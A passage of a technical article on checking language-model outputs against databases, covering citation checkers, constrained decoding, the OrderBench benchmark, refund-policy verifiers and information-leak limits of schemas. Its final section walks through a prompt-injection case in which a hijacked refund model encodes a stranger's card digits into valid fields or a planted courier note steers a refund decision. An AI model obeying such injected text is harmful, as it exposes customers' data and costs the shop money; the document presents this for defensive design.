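Next it resolves the reference to an identifier. If there is a DOI, the program can ask the DOI system which title belongs to it. This reference has none, so the program searches by title. CiteCheck searches Crossref, where publishers register DOIs, then the large indexes Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and can fall back on a web search. It compares each candidate's title with the cited one using a similarity score based on the Levenshtein distance $d(a,b)$, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn title $a$ into title $b$:

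$$s(a,b) = 1 - \frac{d(a,b)}{\max(|a|,|b|)}$$

Here $|a|$ and $|b|$ are the lengths of the titles. The Copilot title matches exactly, so it scores 1. However, the wrong paper can also score high. The title has 100 characters without its colon, and replacing "Copilot" with "ChatGPT" takes only five substitutions, so an otherwise identical title about ChatGPT would score 0.95. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, therefore accepts a score of 85% or more only if every substantive word in the cited title has a close counterpart in the record.

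Once the program has a candidate, it looks up the candidate's record and compares the remaining fields. The years differ by one, which means little by itself. *Conversing with Copilot* (2022) appeared as a preprint the year before the conference, so genuine citations also give different years. The two author lists share no surnames, which is much stronger evidence against the citation.

CiteCheck has a language model compare the reference with the record and score their agreement from 0 to 10. Two fixed thresholds then determine whether the reference is labelled exact, minor error or major error. On a set of physics references that included deliberate corruptions, CiteCheck chose the right label 88.9% of the time, 5.7 percentage points more than the best general model without this procedure. Khajavi and colleagues used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to create the corruptions, and real errors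 may be harder to detect.

The last step is a verdict, and different checkers would reach different verdicts on this reference. By CiteCheck's definitions it contains a minor error, because the intended paper exists. Russinovich and colleagues count a substantial mismatch in authors as a failure of identity, as serious as a paper that doesn't exist. The checker in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) adds up weighted scores for the fields. It labels a reference as existing from 0.85 upwards, as fabricated below 0.60, and as unresolved in between. If such a checker gave the Copilot reference full marks for its title and none for anything else, the reference would count as fabricated with a title weight of 0.5, unresolved with 0.7, and existing with 0.9. Kim and colleagues found that the definition of a hallucinated reference changes which checker ranks first,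 and conferences have not agreed on a definition.

For the shop the choice is easier: an order that belongs to another customer counts as no match, and the program does not pay.

The program also needs a rule for when the lookup finds nothing. İlter separates "not found", where every search finished without a match, from "not checked", where at least one search failed. An auditor who counts fabrications must not count a server failure as one. The refund program should withhold the refund in both cases, but it can tell the customer to check the number if it was not found and to try again later if a search failed.

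A "not found" result is stronger evidence of an error when the record is more complete. The shop creates an order by writing it to the database, so a missing order number is almost certainly wrong. Scholarly indexes have gaps, especially for theses, workshop papers and technical reports. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) therefore advises examiners to review failed references by hand rather than reject them automatically.

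### Before, after or during generation

The lookup above happens after the model has answered. A program can also fetch records beforehand and put them in the prompt, which is called retrieval, or it can take a list of permitted values from the database and restrict the model to them as it writes its answer.

| Where the database comes in | What the program does | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
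| Before generation (retrieval) | puts relevant records in the prompt | the model ignores a record or copies it wrongly |
| After generation (lookup) | queries the record for each claim in the answer | the program misses a claim or matches it to the wrong record |
| During generation (constraint) | blocks every token that leads away from the permitted values | the model chooses the wrong permitted value, or the list is out of date |

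Listing a customer's own orders as an enum applies the third method on a small scale. Researchers have also used this method with much larger lists, mainly to answer questions from a knowledge graph, which is a database of entities (people, places, products) and the relations between them. *NaviGATE* (2026) stores the names of all entities in the graph in a prefix tree, in which names that begin with the same tokens share a branch. The mask then works as it does for a schema, except that $L$ is the list of names.

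The model can only produce names listed in the graph. If the graph contained Danny Boyle, Danny DeVito and Danny Glover, then after "Danny" the model could only generate a token that starts one of the three surnames. Every name in the tree ends with a stop token, so the model can't finish at "Danny" unless an entity has that name.

*Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) suggests that the list could come from a catalogue of commercial products instead of a knowledge graph, provided that each name in the catalogue is unique. The model can give several answers at once by writing a separator between them.

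*ReFactX* (2025) applies the constraint to whole facts. In one example, a model gave the wrong birth date for the film director Danny Boyle without the constraint and the right one with it. Once the model has written Boyle's name and the relation "date of birth", it can only continue with the date in the knowledge base, so the constraint is in effect a lookup in mid-sentence. *GraphRAFT* (2025) instead has the model write a database query, allows only queries that are valid for the graph, and takes the answer from the database.

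These constraints guarantee that the output is in the record, but they may do little for accuracy. The survey *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) discusses GCR, a system that restricts a model's reasoning to paths that exist in a graph. When researchers removed the restriction on one benchmark, the share of correct answers hardly changed, but far fewer of those answers came with a valid path. The model apparently reached the same answers either way, and the constraint mainly made its reasoning checkable. This may be partly because GCR does not constrain the step that combines paths into a final answer.

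A constraint also hides slips that a lookup would catch, such as the swapped digits in 482931. The model has to choose an existing order, which may be the right one or a different purchase by the same customer, and a later existence check will pass either way. The program should therefore still compare the order's other fields with the customer's complaint.

### Checking numbers against public statistics

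Google tried both retrieval and lookup on numerical claims in its 2024 DataGemma models. Both versions used Data Commons, Google's collection of public datasets, as the outside record. *Knowing When to Ask* (2024) describes them.

In the first, retrieval interleaved generation, a fine-tuned model writes a question next to each statistic it produces. If it writes that unemployment in Ohio was 4% in some year, it adds a question about Ohio's unemployment rate that year. Other software translates the question into a structured query and fetches the value from Data Commons. A program can then compare the model's number with the recorded one, since both are answers to the same question.

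In the second version, retrieval augmented generation, a fine-tuned model identifies which variables the user's question involves. A program then fetches their values and adds them to the prompt, and a larger model (Gemini 1.5 Pro) writes the answer.

Statistics are harder to look up than papers because a sentence containing a number rarely specifies what the number measures. "Unemployment in Ohio" could mean a monthly or a yearly figure, with or without seasonal adjustment. If the claim is translated into a query for the wrong series, the database returns a correct answer to a different question. Comparing the claim with the record also requires a tolerance, since "about 4%" may be a fair way to report 4.2%.

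Google has since concentrated on giving any AI agent access to the data. In September 2025 it released a server that agents can query through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools and data (Shah, 2025, *Introducing the Data Commons Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server*). Google says one aim is to reduce hallucinations, and the ONE Data Agent, built by the global organisation ONE, uses the server (Google, 2025, *We’re making public data more usable for AI developers*). In December Google released an extension for its command-line agent (Moscoe, Shah and Betts, 2025, *Announcing the Data Commons Gemini CLI extension*). The server originally had to run on the developer's own machine, which some high-security environments did not permit, so Google began hosting it in February 2026 (Moscoe, 2026, *Access public data insights faster*).

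A connection of this kind makes good data available to the model, but it is not a database check, because the model may not query the server or may misreport the result. To add a check, a developer has to write a program that compares the numbers in the final answer with those the server returned, and blocks or flags the answer if they differ.

### An audit of 111 million references

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how many invented references get into the scientific literature. The study covered 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. The papers came from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, and from a 10% sample of PubMed Central, an archive of life-science journal articles.

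To establish that a reference did not exist, Zhao and colleagues ruled out other explanations in turn. They first set aside references without a title, which made up 18.2% of the data. They then searched for each remaining title in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, accepting small spelling differences and missing subtitles, and matched 95.1% of references. Next, they used GPT-4o-mini to remove items that were not academic works, such as news articles, which left 2.33% unmatched. A second search with cleaned-up titles reduced that to 1.54%.

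The last search was in Google Scholar, which lists some works only because another paper cites them. An invented reference can therefore appear there once a paper cites it. To allow for this, Zhao and colleagues accepted entries based only on citations if they had at least three citations or mentions.

Some of the references that remained were still real. Even before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, a small and fairly stable share had failed to match, because of garbled formatting or gaps in the indexes. Zhao and colleagues treated that share as the error rate of their method and counted only the excess over it. If $\epsilon_t$ is the excess in month $t$ compared with November 2022, adjusted for changes in which venues people cite, and $R_t$ is the number of references that month, the estimated number of hallucinated references is

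$$N_t = R_t \cdot \epsilon_t$$

For August 2025 this gave the following estimates.

| Collection | Share of references hallucinated | Number in the month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The estimate for all of 2025 is 146,932, with the last months projected from a fitted growth curve. Zhao and colleagues call the total conservative, mainly because they looked only for titles that don't exist, so the Copilot reference would have counted as real. To check the method, eight students searched the web for 100 unmatched references from each collection. The share they judged to be invented was broadly in line with the estimates.

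Existing safeguards caught few of these references. arXiv's moderators rejected a disproportionate number of papers that contained them, but 78.8% of the non-existent references still got through. Zhao and colleagues also checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained. This second figure somewhat understates what peer review catches, because it excludes papers that reviewers rejected, perhaps partly for their references.

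Most of the growth in invented references was in papers where no more than a tenth of the references failed to match. A reviewer who spot-checks three or four entries will usually miss them, but a program can check the whole list. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* describes a separate audit, which found that the fake references were on topic, correctly formatted and attributed to real researchers. The audit recommended that publishers run automated checks before peer review.

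These results are a strong reason to look references up, since moderators and reviewers do not routinely do so and clearly miss most of the fakes. They do not show how often a lookup would be right about a particular reference. Zhao and colleagues estimated a total by subtracting a baseline, which works even when the method misjudges many individual entries. A publisher deciding whether to query an author about a single reference cannot correct for errors this way.

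### How often lookups are wrong

İlter's own work shows how badly an automated check can go wrong. In January 2026 he reported that 17% of the references in 50 survey papers on language models could not be traced. After a reader questioned the figure, he repeated the audit and found 13 fabrications among 9,012 references, or 0.14%. None of the 939 references he had originally labelled phantoms was a fabrication.

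Most of the errors came from the extraction step. İlter had extracted the references from PDF files, in which spaces often disappear, so his program read a DOI and the web address after it as a single identifier and failed to find it. The program also extracted nothing from 16 of the papers, which contained nine of the 13 real fabrications. In the second audit he used the papers' source files instead.

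Nine of the fabrications were what İlter calls chimeric references, which combine parts of real publications into one that doesn't exist. Two of them carried the correct arXiv identifier of the paper they distorted. One of these cited the Self-Refine paper with invented authors and "with GPT-4" added to the title. A program that checked only whether the identifier exists would have accepted it. An automatic comparison of authors exposed only two of the nine, partly because the altered titles no longer led to the real papers. İlter found the rest by reading the entries.

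Strict comparison causes the opposite problem, because it flags references that are correct. Denny and colleagues had a program flag references whose authors did not seem to match the record, then checked 828 of them by hand. Only 225 had a real error in the authors, most often a missing name. In 229 cases the printed reference was correct and the library's stored copy was wrong, and another 188 were acceptable variants. Human authors also make many mistakes, and CIDRAP reports that systematic reviews have found errors in about one in four references in medical journals. A checker that rejected every discrepancy would therefore be unusable.

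False alarms matter more when hallucinated references are rare. Kim and colleagues take 2% as a realistic share for papers submitted to a conference. Applying their measured error rates to 1,000 references, 20 of them hallucinated, gives these results.

| Checker | False references caught (of 20) | Real references flagged (of 980) |
|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup only | 4 | 42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, from memory | 10 | 49 |
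| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 19 | 468 |
| bibtex-updater, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20 | 36 |

GPT-5.1 with database searches did so badly partly because it tended to flag a reference as soon as one database lacked it. Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv each cover only part of the literature, so one of them will often lack a real paper. GPT-5.1 had already flagged 41% of real references when working from memory, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's false alarms more than tripled when it used searches in the same way.

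The checker in the last row runs an ordinary program first and passes only uncertain cases to a model. Kim and colleagues developed that program, bibtex-updater, alongside the benchmark and present its results as an upper bound. Even so, nearly two thirds of its flags would be false alarms. Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a reference only when it is missing from every database or when a field contradicts the record, and leaving other doubtful cases to a person.

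## The view that validation must reach the meaning of an answer

A database lookup can confirm that order 482913 exists and belongs to the customer who is asking, but the model's answer can still be wrong. She may have asked for a new kettle, not her money back, and the model may have returned "refund" anyway. Some researchers therefore regard structured output as an interface for passing a model's answer to a program, not as a safeguard. They want developers to check what an answer means before a program acts on it.

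The best argument for this view is that enforcing a schema prevents only malformed answers, which were noticeable and fairly harmless. In a program that makes payments, the parser rejects a malformed answer before any money is sent, but a well-formed answer with the wrong content leads to a wrong payment. With a schema, the developer may therefore see no errors in the log and still have as many wrong payments as before.

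Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, measured how often answers fit a schema but are wrong, using three small open models that had to solve short problems and answer in JSON. When the prompt only asked for the format, 61.5% of answers fitted the schema, and 49.5% of all answers fitted it but were wrong. When the schema was enforced, all the answers fitted it and 88.9% were wrong. In another test, a small model wrote calls to a calendar program under an enforced schema. All 200 calls were valid, but only 96 were right. In one, a request for a 30-minute meeting became a 180-minute booking, which a calendar program would accept. Whether the schema itself causes such errors is a separate dispute.

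Vendors and industry bodies largely agree that a valid format is not enough. Google tells developers who use Gemini that structured output guarantees correct JSON syntax but not correct values, and that their own code should validate the result. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Designing Prompt Injection-Resilient LLMs* (2026) advises treating a model's output as untrusted input and checking types, limits and authorisation before it triggers an action. Views differ on how often correctly formatted answers are wrong, and how many of those errors ordinary code can catch.

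### OrderBench

Li (2026), in *When JSON Is Not Enough*, built a benchmark called OrderBench around a small invented restaurant. The menu has seven items with sizes, allergens, dietary tags and a list of permitted changes. There are 300 customer orders, 30 in each of ten categories:

- simple orders
- particular quantities and sizes
- ingredients to leave out
- changes that apply to only some of the items
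- changes that several items share
- orders that are safe despite an allergy
- orders that conflict with an allergy
- orders that conflict with a diet
- items that are not on the menu
- changes that the kitchen does not offer

The model has to return a status (accepted, needs clarification or rejected for safety), the items, the customer's constraints, a clarifying question and its reasons. The correct answers come from hand-written rules. Li ran four open models on every order in two modes, prompt-only and schema, for a total of 2,400 calls. Both modes included the schema as text in the prompt, and in schema mode the provider also enforced it.

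An accepted order counts as a semantic success only if the status is right, the items match exactly in quantity, size, additions, removals and special instructions, and the object preserves every allergy and dietary constraint the customer stated. If the restaurant should not accept the order, the model must choose the right status, leave the item list empty and still record the constraints exactly. An unsafe acceptance is an object marked "accepted" that conflicts with an allergy or diet or contains something the restaurant doesn't offer. Forgetting a default size is a semantic failure but not an unsafe acceptance.

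| Model | Mode | Fits schema | Semantic success | Unsafe acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | prompt only | 100% | 83.0% | 0.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | schema | 100% | 81.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | prompt only | 100% | 31.3% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | schema | 100% | 30.7% | 14.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | prompt only | 68.7% | 31.7% | 13.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | schema | 100% | 36.0% | 8.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | prompt only | 91.7% | 0.0% | 45.0% |
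| Gemma 2 2B | schema | 100% | 2.0% | 41.7% |

Gemma's figure of 41.7% understates the problem, because all the unsafe acceptances came from five of the ten categories. Gemma wrongly accepted 125 of the 150 orders in those five. GPT-OSS accepted none of them in schema mode, but 150 orders are too few to rule out a true rate of about 2%, which would be too high for a restaurant that serves people with peanut allergies.

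Because both modes used the same orders, Li could compare them order by order with McNemar's test, which looks only at the orders on which the two modes gave different results. Gemma in schema mode got six orders right that it got wrong in prompt-only mode, and none the other way round. If the modes were equally good, the chance of all six differences pointing the same way would be

$$p = 2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^6 \approx 0.031$$

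so the improvement is statistically significant, though of little use to a restaurant that would still get 98% of its orders wrong. None of the other three models changed significantly in semantic success.

Unsafe acceptances fell significantly for the two smallest models, from 40 orders to 25 for Llama (p = 0.001) and from 135 to 125 for Gemma (p = 0.013). Only the Llama result would remain significant after a standard correction for the eight such tests Li ran. Enforcing a schema may therefore make a small model somewhat safer, which is more than the interface view strictly predicts, but a large share of the unsafe acceptances remained.

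Two failures by Qwen3 in schema mode illustrate what the numbers mean. One customer said that she could have no dairy and then asked for cheese sauce on her fries, and the model accepted the order. Another wanted two vegan bowls, only one of them with avocado. In simplified form, the right items were

```json
[{"item": "vegan bowl", "quantity": 1, "add": ["avocado"]},
 {"item": "vegan bowl", "quantity": 1, "add": []}]
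```

and the model returned

```json
[{"item": "vegan bowl", "quantity": 2, "add": ["avocado"]}]
```

Li recommends a domain verifier as the remedy but did not test one. The benchmark's scoring program compares each object with the right answer, which a real restaurant does not have. Still, the category results suggest what ordinary code could do. Of the 193 unsafe acceptances in schema mode, 111 came from orders for something the restaurant doesn't offer. A menu lookup would stop these, unless the model had substituted something that is on the menu. The other 82 came from orders involving an allergy or a diet. A rule could compare each item's ingredients with the customer's constraints, but only if the model had recorded them. No rule would stop the two avocado bowls, because a restaurant can sell two bowls with avocado.

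### How far the result carries over to better models

OrderBench is synthetic, and each order is a single message. Li used one prompt and one provider, and tested no frontier closed model. The benchmark also defines success strictly. GPT-OSS failed on 56 orders in schema mode, but it chose the right status in 52 of them, so its mistakes were nearly all in the items or the recorded constraints. Li acknowledges that the percentages do not estimate how often a real ordering system would fail.

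*The Structured Output Benchmark* partly fills the gap, since its 21 models include GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models had to extract facts from a text into a schema. Most complied with the schema almost perfectly, but the best got only 83.0% of the values right on ordinary text and 23.7% on meeting transcripts. GPT-5.4, which ranked first overall, fitted the schema in 99.3% of its answers and got every value right in 46.9%. This scoring is also strict, and counts "United States" as wrong where the answer key has "American". The researchers turned off the models' reasoning where they could, and newer models with reasoning turned on would probably do better. The researchers' company also has its own model in the ranking.

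*Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* (Shapiro, Al-Khatib and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in office tasks with the older GPT-4o-mini. When the model extracted fields from invoices and complaints, 1,194 answers passed the schema, but an automatic scorer flagged 642 of them for scoring below 0.99. It flagged only 9 of 737 summaries. No person had confirmed the errors. The average extraction score in the three best set-ups was about 0.9, so many flagged answers were probably wrong in only a field or two, though one wrong field is enough to make a refund wrong.

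The evidence supports the general claim well, since many valid answers had wrong values in each of three benchmarks that used different tasks and models. It doesn't show how often a current frontier model would misread a simple refund request, and such errors may be rare. The shop still needs the checks because it handles many requests and even rare errors cost money.

### The refund assistant with a full stack of checks

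Li proposes several layers: enforce a strict schema, validate the object against the catalogue and the safety policy, fail closed if that validation fails, and log the model's output with the verifier's decision. For the shop, the catalogue is the order database and the policy is its refund rules. The table shows what happens to five faulty answers. Unless noted otherwise, the customer has bought the $64.00 kettle.

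| Faulty answer | Schema | Order lookup | Refund rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| refund, order 482931, 6,400 cents | passes | stops it: no such order | – |
| refund, order 482913, 64,000 cents | stops it: above the maximum of 50,000 | – | – |
| refund, order 482913, 46,000 cents | passes | passes | stop it: she paid only $64.00 |
| refund, order 482913, 6,400 cents, requested from a stranger's account | passes | stops it: the order is not on that account | – |
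| refund, order 482913, 6,400 cents, when she asked for a new kettle | passes | passes | pass |

If the model gives the wrong order number, the lookup catches the error unless the number belongs to another of the customer's purchases. In that case, the rule that compares the amount with the price paid will usually catch it, as long as the model did not also take the amount from that order.

The $500 ceiling stops the most excessive amounts, but it cannot reflect what a particular customer paid. A more useful rule runs after the lookup and sets the limit from the price in the database.

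A refund that looks valid can still go to the wrong person. If the order exists and the amount is right, only the account number in the lookup reveals the error. Checking that number would not stop someone who has stolen the customer's password.

The refund schema has no field for the payee, so the model cannot choose the wrong card, and the program pays the card that the customer used. If the model could choose, a rule that accepts any card on the account would be too weak. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, found a similar gap in a simulated bank, where one rule allowed transfers only to people whom the user had named or already paid. Hidden instructions never got money to the attacker's account, but in 8 of 288 attacked runs the agent diverted the payment to somebody else in the transaction history, which the rule allowed. For a benchmark shop, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026),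 in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, wrote rules that track each order's original payment method.

Nothing in the stack stops the last answer in the table, because a $64.00 refund for a $64.00 kettle is valid. The shop can show the customer the proposed action ("We will refund $64.00 for your kettle") and wait for her to agree. This guards against misunderstandings, but not against a customer who is lying.

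A program that finds no order 482931 should fail closed and not try the closest number that does exist, because a wrong guess could cost the shop money. Li advises asking the customer and not repairing safety-critical fields automatically. The layers also work only if the checker and the program that executes the call read the same object under the same schema. *Oops!... I Parsed It Again* (2026) documented in November that deployed software does not always meet this condition for tool calls.

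Shapiro and colleagues recommend logging three things separately: what the provider returned, whether the schema accepted it, and what the task check or reviewer decided. A single "success" entry would not show whether an answer was correct or only valid. A full log also lets the shop test a new rule on old requests. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) did this with a simulated refund agent that proposed 847 actions for 200 requests. The rules allowed 423 actions, denied 312 and sent 112 to a person. Replaying the log with the refund limit raised from $500 to $1,000 showed that 89 of the denied actions would have gone through.

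### Tests of domain verifiers

Researchers have tested verifiers mostly on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which a simulated customer asks an agent to change a booking or an order. The score depends on whether the database ends up in the right state. In the benchmark's airline tasks, the tools carry out any well-formed call, even one that the airline's written policy forbids.

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, found that 78% of GPT-4o-mini's failures in their tests produced no error message. They added four short programs that read the database before each change and block the change if it breaks a rule. The agent's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. With GPT-5.2, the rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, though they did not repeat that test. In one task, the customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation.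 Agents with the checks handled it correctly in all 16 attempts, while agents without them did so in at most one of 16. The check worked because it read the booking itself and did not depend on the customer's account.

Palumbo and colleagues tested a larger set of rules with three stronger models, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks, although Gemini's fell slightly. On the retail tasks it rose only from 86.3% to 87.4%. Reddy and colleagues had found no gain in retail, which they explain by noting that the retail tools already refuse many forbidden changes, so a separate verifier repeats their checks. The shop could likewise build its rules into the refund tool, because the rules need to be enforced by code, whether in the tool or in a separate verifier.

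Success rates can miss policy violations, so Yu and colleagues counted them directly. They had a language model turn the written policy into rules once, in advance, and ordinary code enforced them. The share of state-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% in the airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% in retail. These figures cover only the policy clauses that the researchers had encoded for scoring.

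Verifiers make mistakes too. Reddy and colleagues' rule on cancellations was right all 161 times it blocked a call, but their rule on baggage was right in only 2 of 42 blocks. Yu and colleagues' language model turned an instruction to authenticate users before any action into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that authenticate users. When they switched off the automatic tests that catch such defects, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work. Even the finished airline rules refused some cabin upgrades that the policy allows.

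Errors of this sort also occur in rules that people write by hand. An example in the Amazon Web Services guide *Understanding Cedar policies* limits refunds to "$500 or less", but its code permits only amounts under 500. Everything the code does not permit is forbidden, so a customer who is owed exactly $500 gets no refund until somebody notices. That is a nuisance, but wrongly allowing a refund would be worse. By contrast, Reddy and colleagues let a call go ahead if one of their checks crashes. This avoids spoiling a benchmark run with false blocks, but a shop should not do the same for payments.

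### What the checks cost

The layers written in ordinary code add very little delay. In Ray's calendar test, enforcing the schema added 0.06 seconds to a call of 1.63 seconds. Palumbo and colleagues measured a median of 0.72 milliseconds per policy check with 32 agents running at once, and average run time changed by less than 7%. Verification by a second model is slower. When Yu and colleagues had a model read the conversation before each change, the average airline conversation took 37.1 seconds, against 21.3 seconds with coded rules, and success rates did not differ significantly. A shop should therefore write a rule in code whenever the database contains the facts needed to decide it.

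False refusals and referrals to staff are probably a bigger drawback than computing time. In the simulated bank, the agent completed 79.2% of ordinary tasks without Yu and colleagues' rules and 70.8% with them, but there were only 16 different tasks, so the difference could be due to chance. The simulated refund agent referred 112 actions to a person for every 200 requests. A real shop would have to pay staff to review these actions, and overloaded staff may start approving everything.

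Outside services add a risk of outages. The shop runs its own order database, but it may rely on others for the model, the courier's tracking data and payment. If each of these three services is available 99.5% of the time and they fail independently, all three are available only 98.5% of the time. A program that fails closed will delay refunds during the other 1.5%. Usage limits can cause far more trouble than outages. In a run of 100 structured-output calls to Claude described in *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026), 45 hit the provider's rate limit and the service rejected another 10. These failures reflect one account's limits, not Claude's usual reliability, but a shop could have the same problem on its busiest day of the year. The shop needs a queue for requests it could not check, and someone to work through them.

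Checks can also send customers' data to more companies. A lookup in the shop's own database sends nothing out, but the model's provider usually receives the customer's message, and an outside checker would receive whatever the program passes to it. Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes an arrangement under which the company does not retain a client's data. The arrangement does not cover data that third-party tools and integrations process, and Anthropic requires 30 days' retention for its newest models unless it expressly authorises an exception. The shop can limit the exposure by sending each outside service only the identifier it needs, such as a tracking number for a courier.

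## How much an attacker can still extract through valid answers

Suppose the shop adds staff notes to the refund assistant's prompt, and one note contains another customer's card number. The schema has no free-text field, so a customer who hijacks the model through her own message can't make it write the number in a sentence, but she can tell it to put the first six digits in `order_number`. The answer is valid, the lookup finds no such order, and the program fails closed. If the reply then reads "We could not find order 550692", she has six of the sixteen digits and can get the rest with two more requests, even though the schema and the lookup both worked as designed.

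The number of different answers that a schema allows limits how much can leak this way, and developers can count them before launch.

### Counting the valid answers

If a schema allows $N$ different answers, its capacity is $\log_2 N$ bits, the most information that one answer can carry. One bit is enough to halve a list of possibilities. Take a schema with a Boolean, an enum of five values and a whole number from 0 to 10:

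$$C = \log_2(2 \times 5 \times 11) = \log_2 110 \approx 6.8 \text{ bits}$$

There are $10^{16}$ sixteen-digit numbers, so each holds about 53 bits. Seven answers with 110 possible values each can distinguish only $110^7$, or about $2 \times 10^{14}$, of these numbers, so an attacker needs at least eight answers to extract one. A single free-text field of 100 characters could carry the whole number, because with 95 printable characters it has room for 657 bits.

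The theory behind this count comes from quantitative information flow, a branch of computer security that measures how much an observer can learn about a program's secret input from its output. In *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009), Smith measures this by the observer's chance of guessing the secret in one try. He shows that if all secrets are equally likely and the program always gives the same output for the same secret, seeing the output multiplies that chance by the number of possible outputs. With 110 possible answers, the chance of guessing a sixteen-digit number rises from 1 in $10^{16}$ to 110 in $10^{16}$.

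Smith preferred this measure to the usual average because an average can be small even when the leak is serious. In one of his examples, a program prints a secret number in full if it is divisible by eight and prints 1 otherwise. For a 64-bit secret, the average leak is only about 8 bits, even though the observer learns the entire secret one time in eight. Smith's measure, which is based on the number of possible outputs, gives 61 bits.

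A language model may give different answers to the same input, because the server draws its tokens at random. Mestel (2019), in *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems*, uses a formula that also covers random systems:

$$C = \log_2 \sum_y \max_x p(y \mid x)$$

Here $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability of answer $y$ when the secret is $x$. No probability exceeds 1, so the sum is at most $N$, the number of answers, and $\log_2 N$ remains an upper limit. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) applies the same limit to each message that a manipulated language model sends through a typed boundary. By a standard theorem, later processing can't increase what the message reveals if the code that does it has no access to the secret.

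The refund schema can carry a lot of information even without a free-text field. Three decisions, a million order numbers and 50,001 amounts make 150 billion possible answers, or 37 bits per answer, so two answers could carry a card number. The shop can reduce this by listing the customer's own orders as an enum and taking the amount from the database. For a customer with eight orders, that leaves 27 possible answers (three decisions times nine order values, including "none of these"), or 4.8 bits per answer, and the attacker needs at least twelve answers to extract a card number.

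How much an attacker can extract depends on how many outcomes she can tell apart, as Mestel makes explicit. The customer never sees the JSON, only a reply that the shop writes from a template. If there are five fixed replies (refunded, declined, passed to staff, order not found, try again later), each reply gives the attacker at most 2.3 bits, and extracting a card number takes at least 23 requests. A template that repeats the order number removes most of this protection, as in the example above, so the program should not repeat a value from the model until the lookup has confirmed it.

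### How leaks add up

Many programs leak far less than their capacity. *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* (2010) gives the example of a program that checks a random 64-bit password, which has two outcomes and so a capacity of one bit. But a guess is almost certain to be wrong, and learning that it is wrong reveals almost nothing, so a guess leaks only about $3.5 \times 10^{-18}$ bits on average.

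According to *Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015), a program reaches its capacity when the secret alone determines the output and all outputs are equally likely. A refund assistant working as intended will leak far less than its capacity, because its decisions depend mainly on the kettle being returned rather than on the secret. An attacker who has hijacked the model can get much closer to capacity by choosing how it encodes the secret, for instance as "refund" if the next digit is odd and "decline" if it is even. The model may make mistakes when it encodes a long number, so she may have to repeat some requests. Developers should still plan for the full capacity, since they can't know how well an attacker's encoding will work.

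Repetition multiplies the possibilities. If each answer can take $N$ values, $n$ answers can form $N^n$ sequences, so they carry up to

$$\log_2 N^n = n \log_2 N \text{ bits}$$

How quickly an attacker approaches this total depends on what each reply reveals. Smith compares two programs that each return one bit. One checks whether a guess equals the secret, and the other checks which of the two is larger. After $k$ guesses, an attacker can distinguish up to $2^k$ cases with the comparison but only $k+1$ with the equality test.

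Under the shop's rules, a refund can't exceed the price the customer paid. Suppose the program applied this rule before checking who owned the order, and told the customer when she had asked for too much. She could enter a neighbour's order number and work out what he paid. If the price was between $0 and $500, she could find it to the cent in 16 requests by halving the range each time. If the program only confirmed exact prices, she might need 50,000 requests. The program should look up the order under the customer's own account before comparing the refund with the price.

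Mestel proved that in deterministic systems with a finite number of states, the total leak grows over time either logarithmically or linearly. He regards logarithmic growth as safe and linear growth as dangerous. Smith's two tests illustrate the difference. A thousand equality tests reveal at most about 10 bits, while a thousand comparisons can reveal 1,000 if the secret is that long. An assistant that takes instructions from an attacker is one of the dangerous systems, because the attacker can ask about a new part of the secret each time.

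### Leaking secrets and steering decisions

The calculation so far covers leaked secrets. An outsider can also use a valid answer to influence what the system does, and the number of bits is a poor measure of the damage this can cause.

If a hijacked model reveals whether a card number is odd or even, the attacker gains one bit and still has $5 \times 10^{15}$ candidates. If the courier's note makes the model answer "damaged", the courier has also used one bit, but the shop pays out $64.00. No secret has leaked, and a narrower schema would not have helped, since a decision needs at least two outcomes. A monthly cap on the total refunded per account would do more to contain the loss.

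This is why FIDES labels secrecy and trust separately. Besides blocking actions that rest on untrusted data, it can stop data from leaving unless every recipient has permission to read it. Costa and colleagues point out that this secrecy policy limits what an injection can send out but doesn't stop the injection itself. A shop that used their option of accepting a one-bit untrusted answer would have to work out what that bit can trigger.

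One bit can also leak the whole secret if the secret is a yes or a no, such as whether a clinic treats a particular person or a law firm holds a particular contract. Most experiments on what narrow answers reveal have tested secrets of this kind.

### Evidence that yes/no answers leak

Researchers who studied classifiers between 2016 and 2021 found that hiding a model's confidence scores gave limited protection. An attacker could still use the labels alone to train a copy of the model, or to test whether a record had been in the training data by altering it slightly and seeing how easily the label changed.

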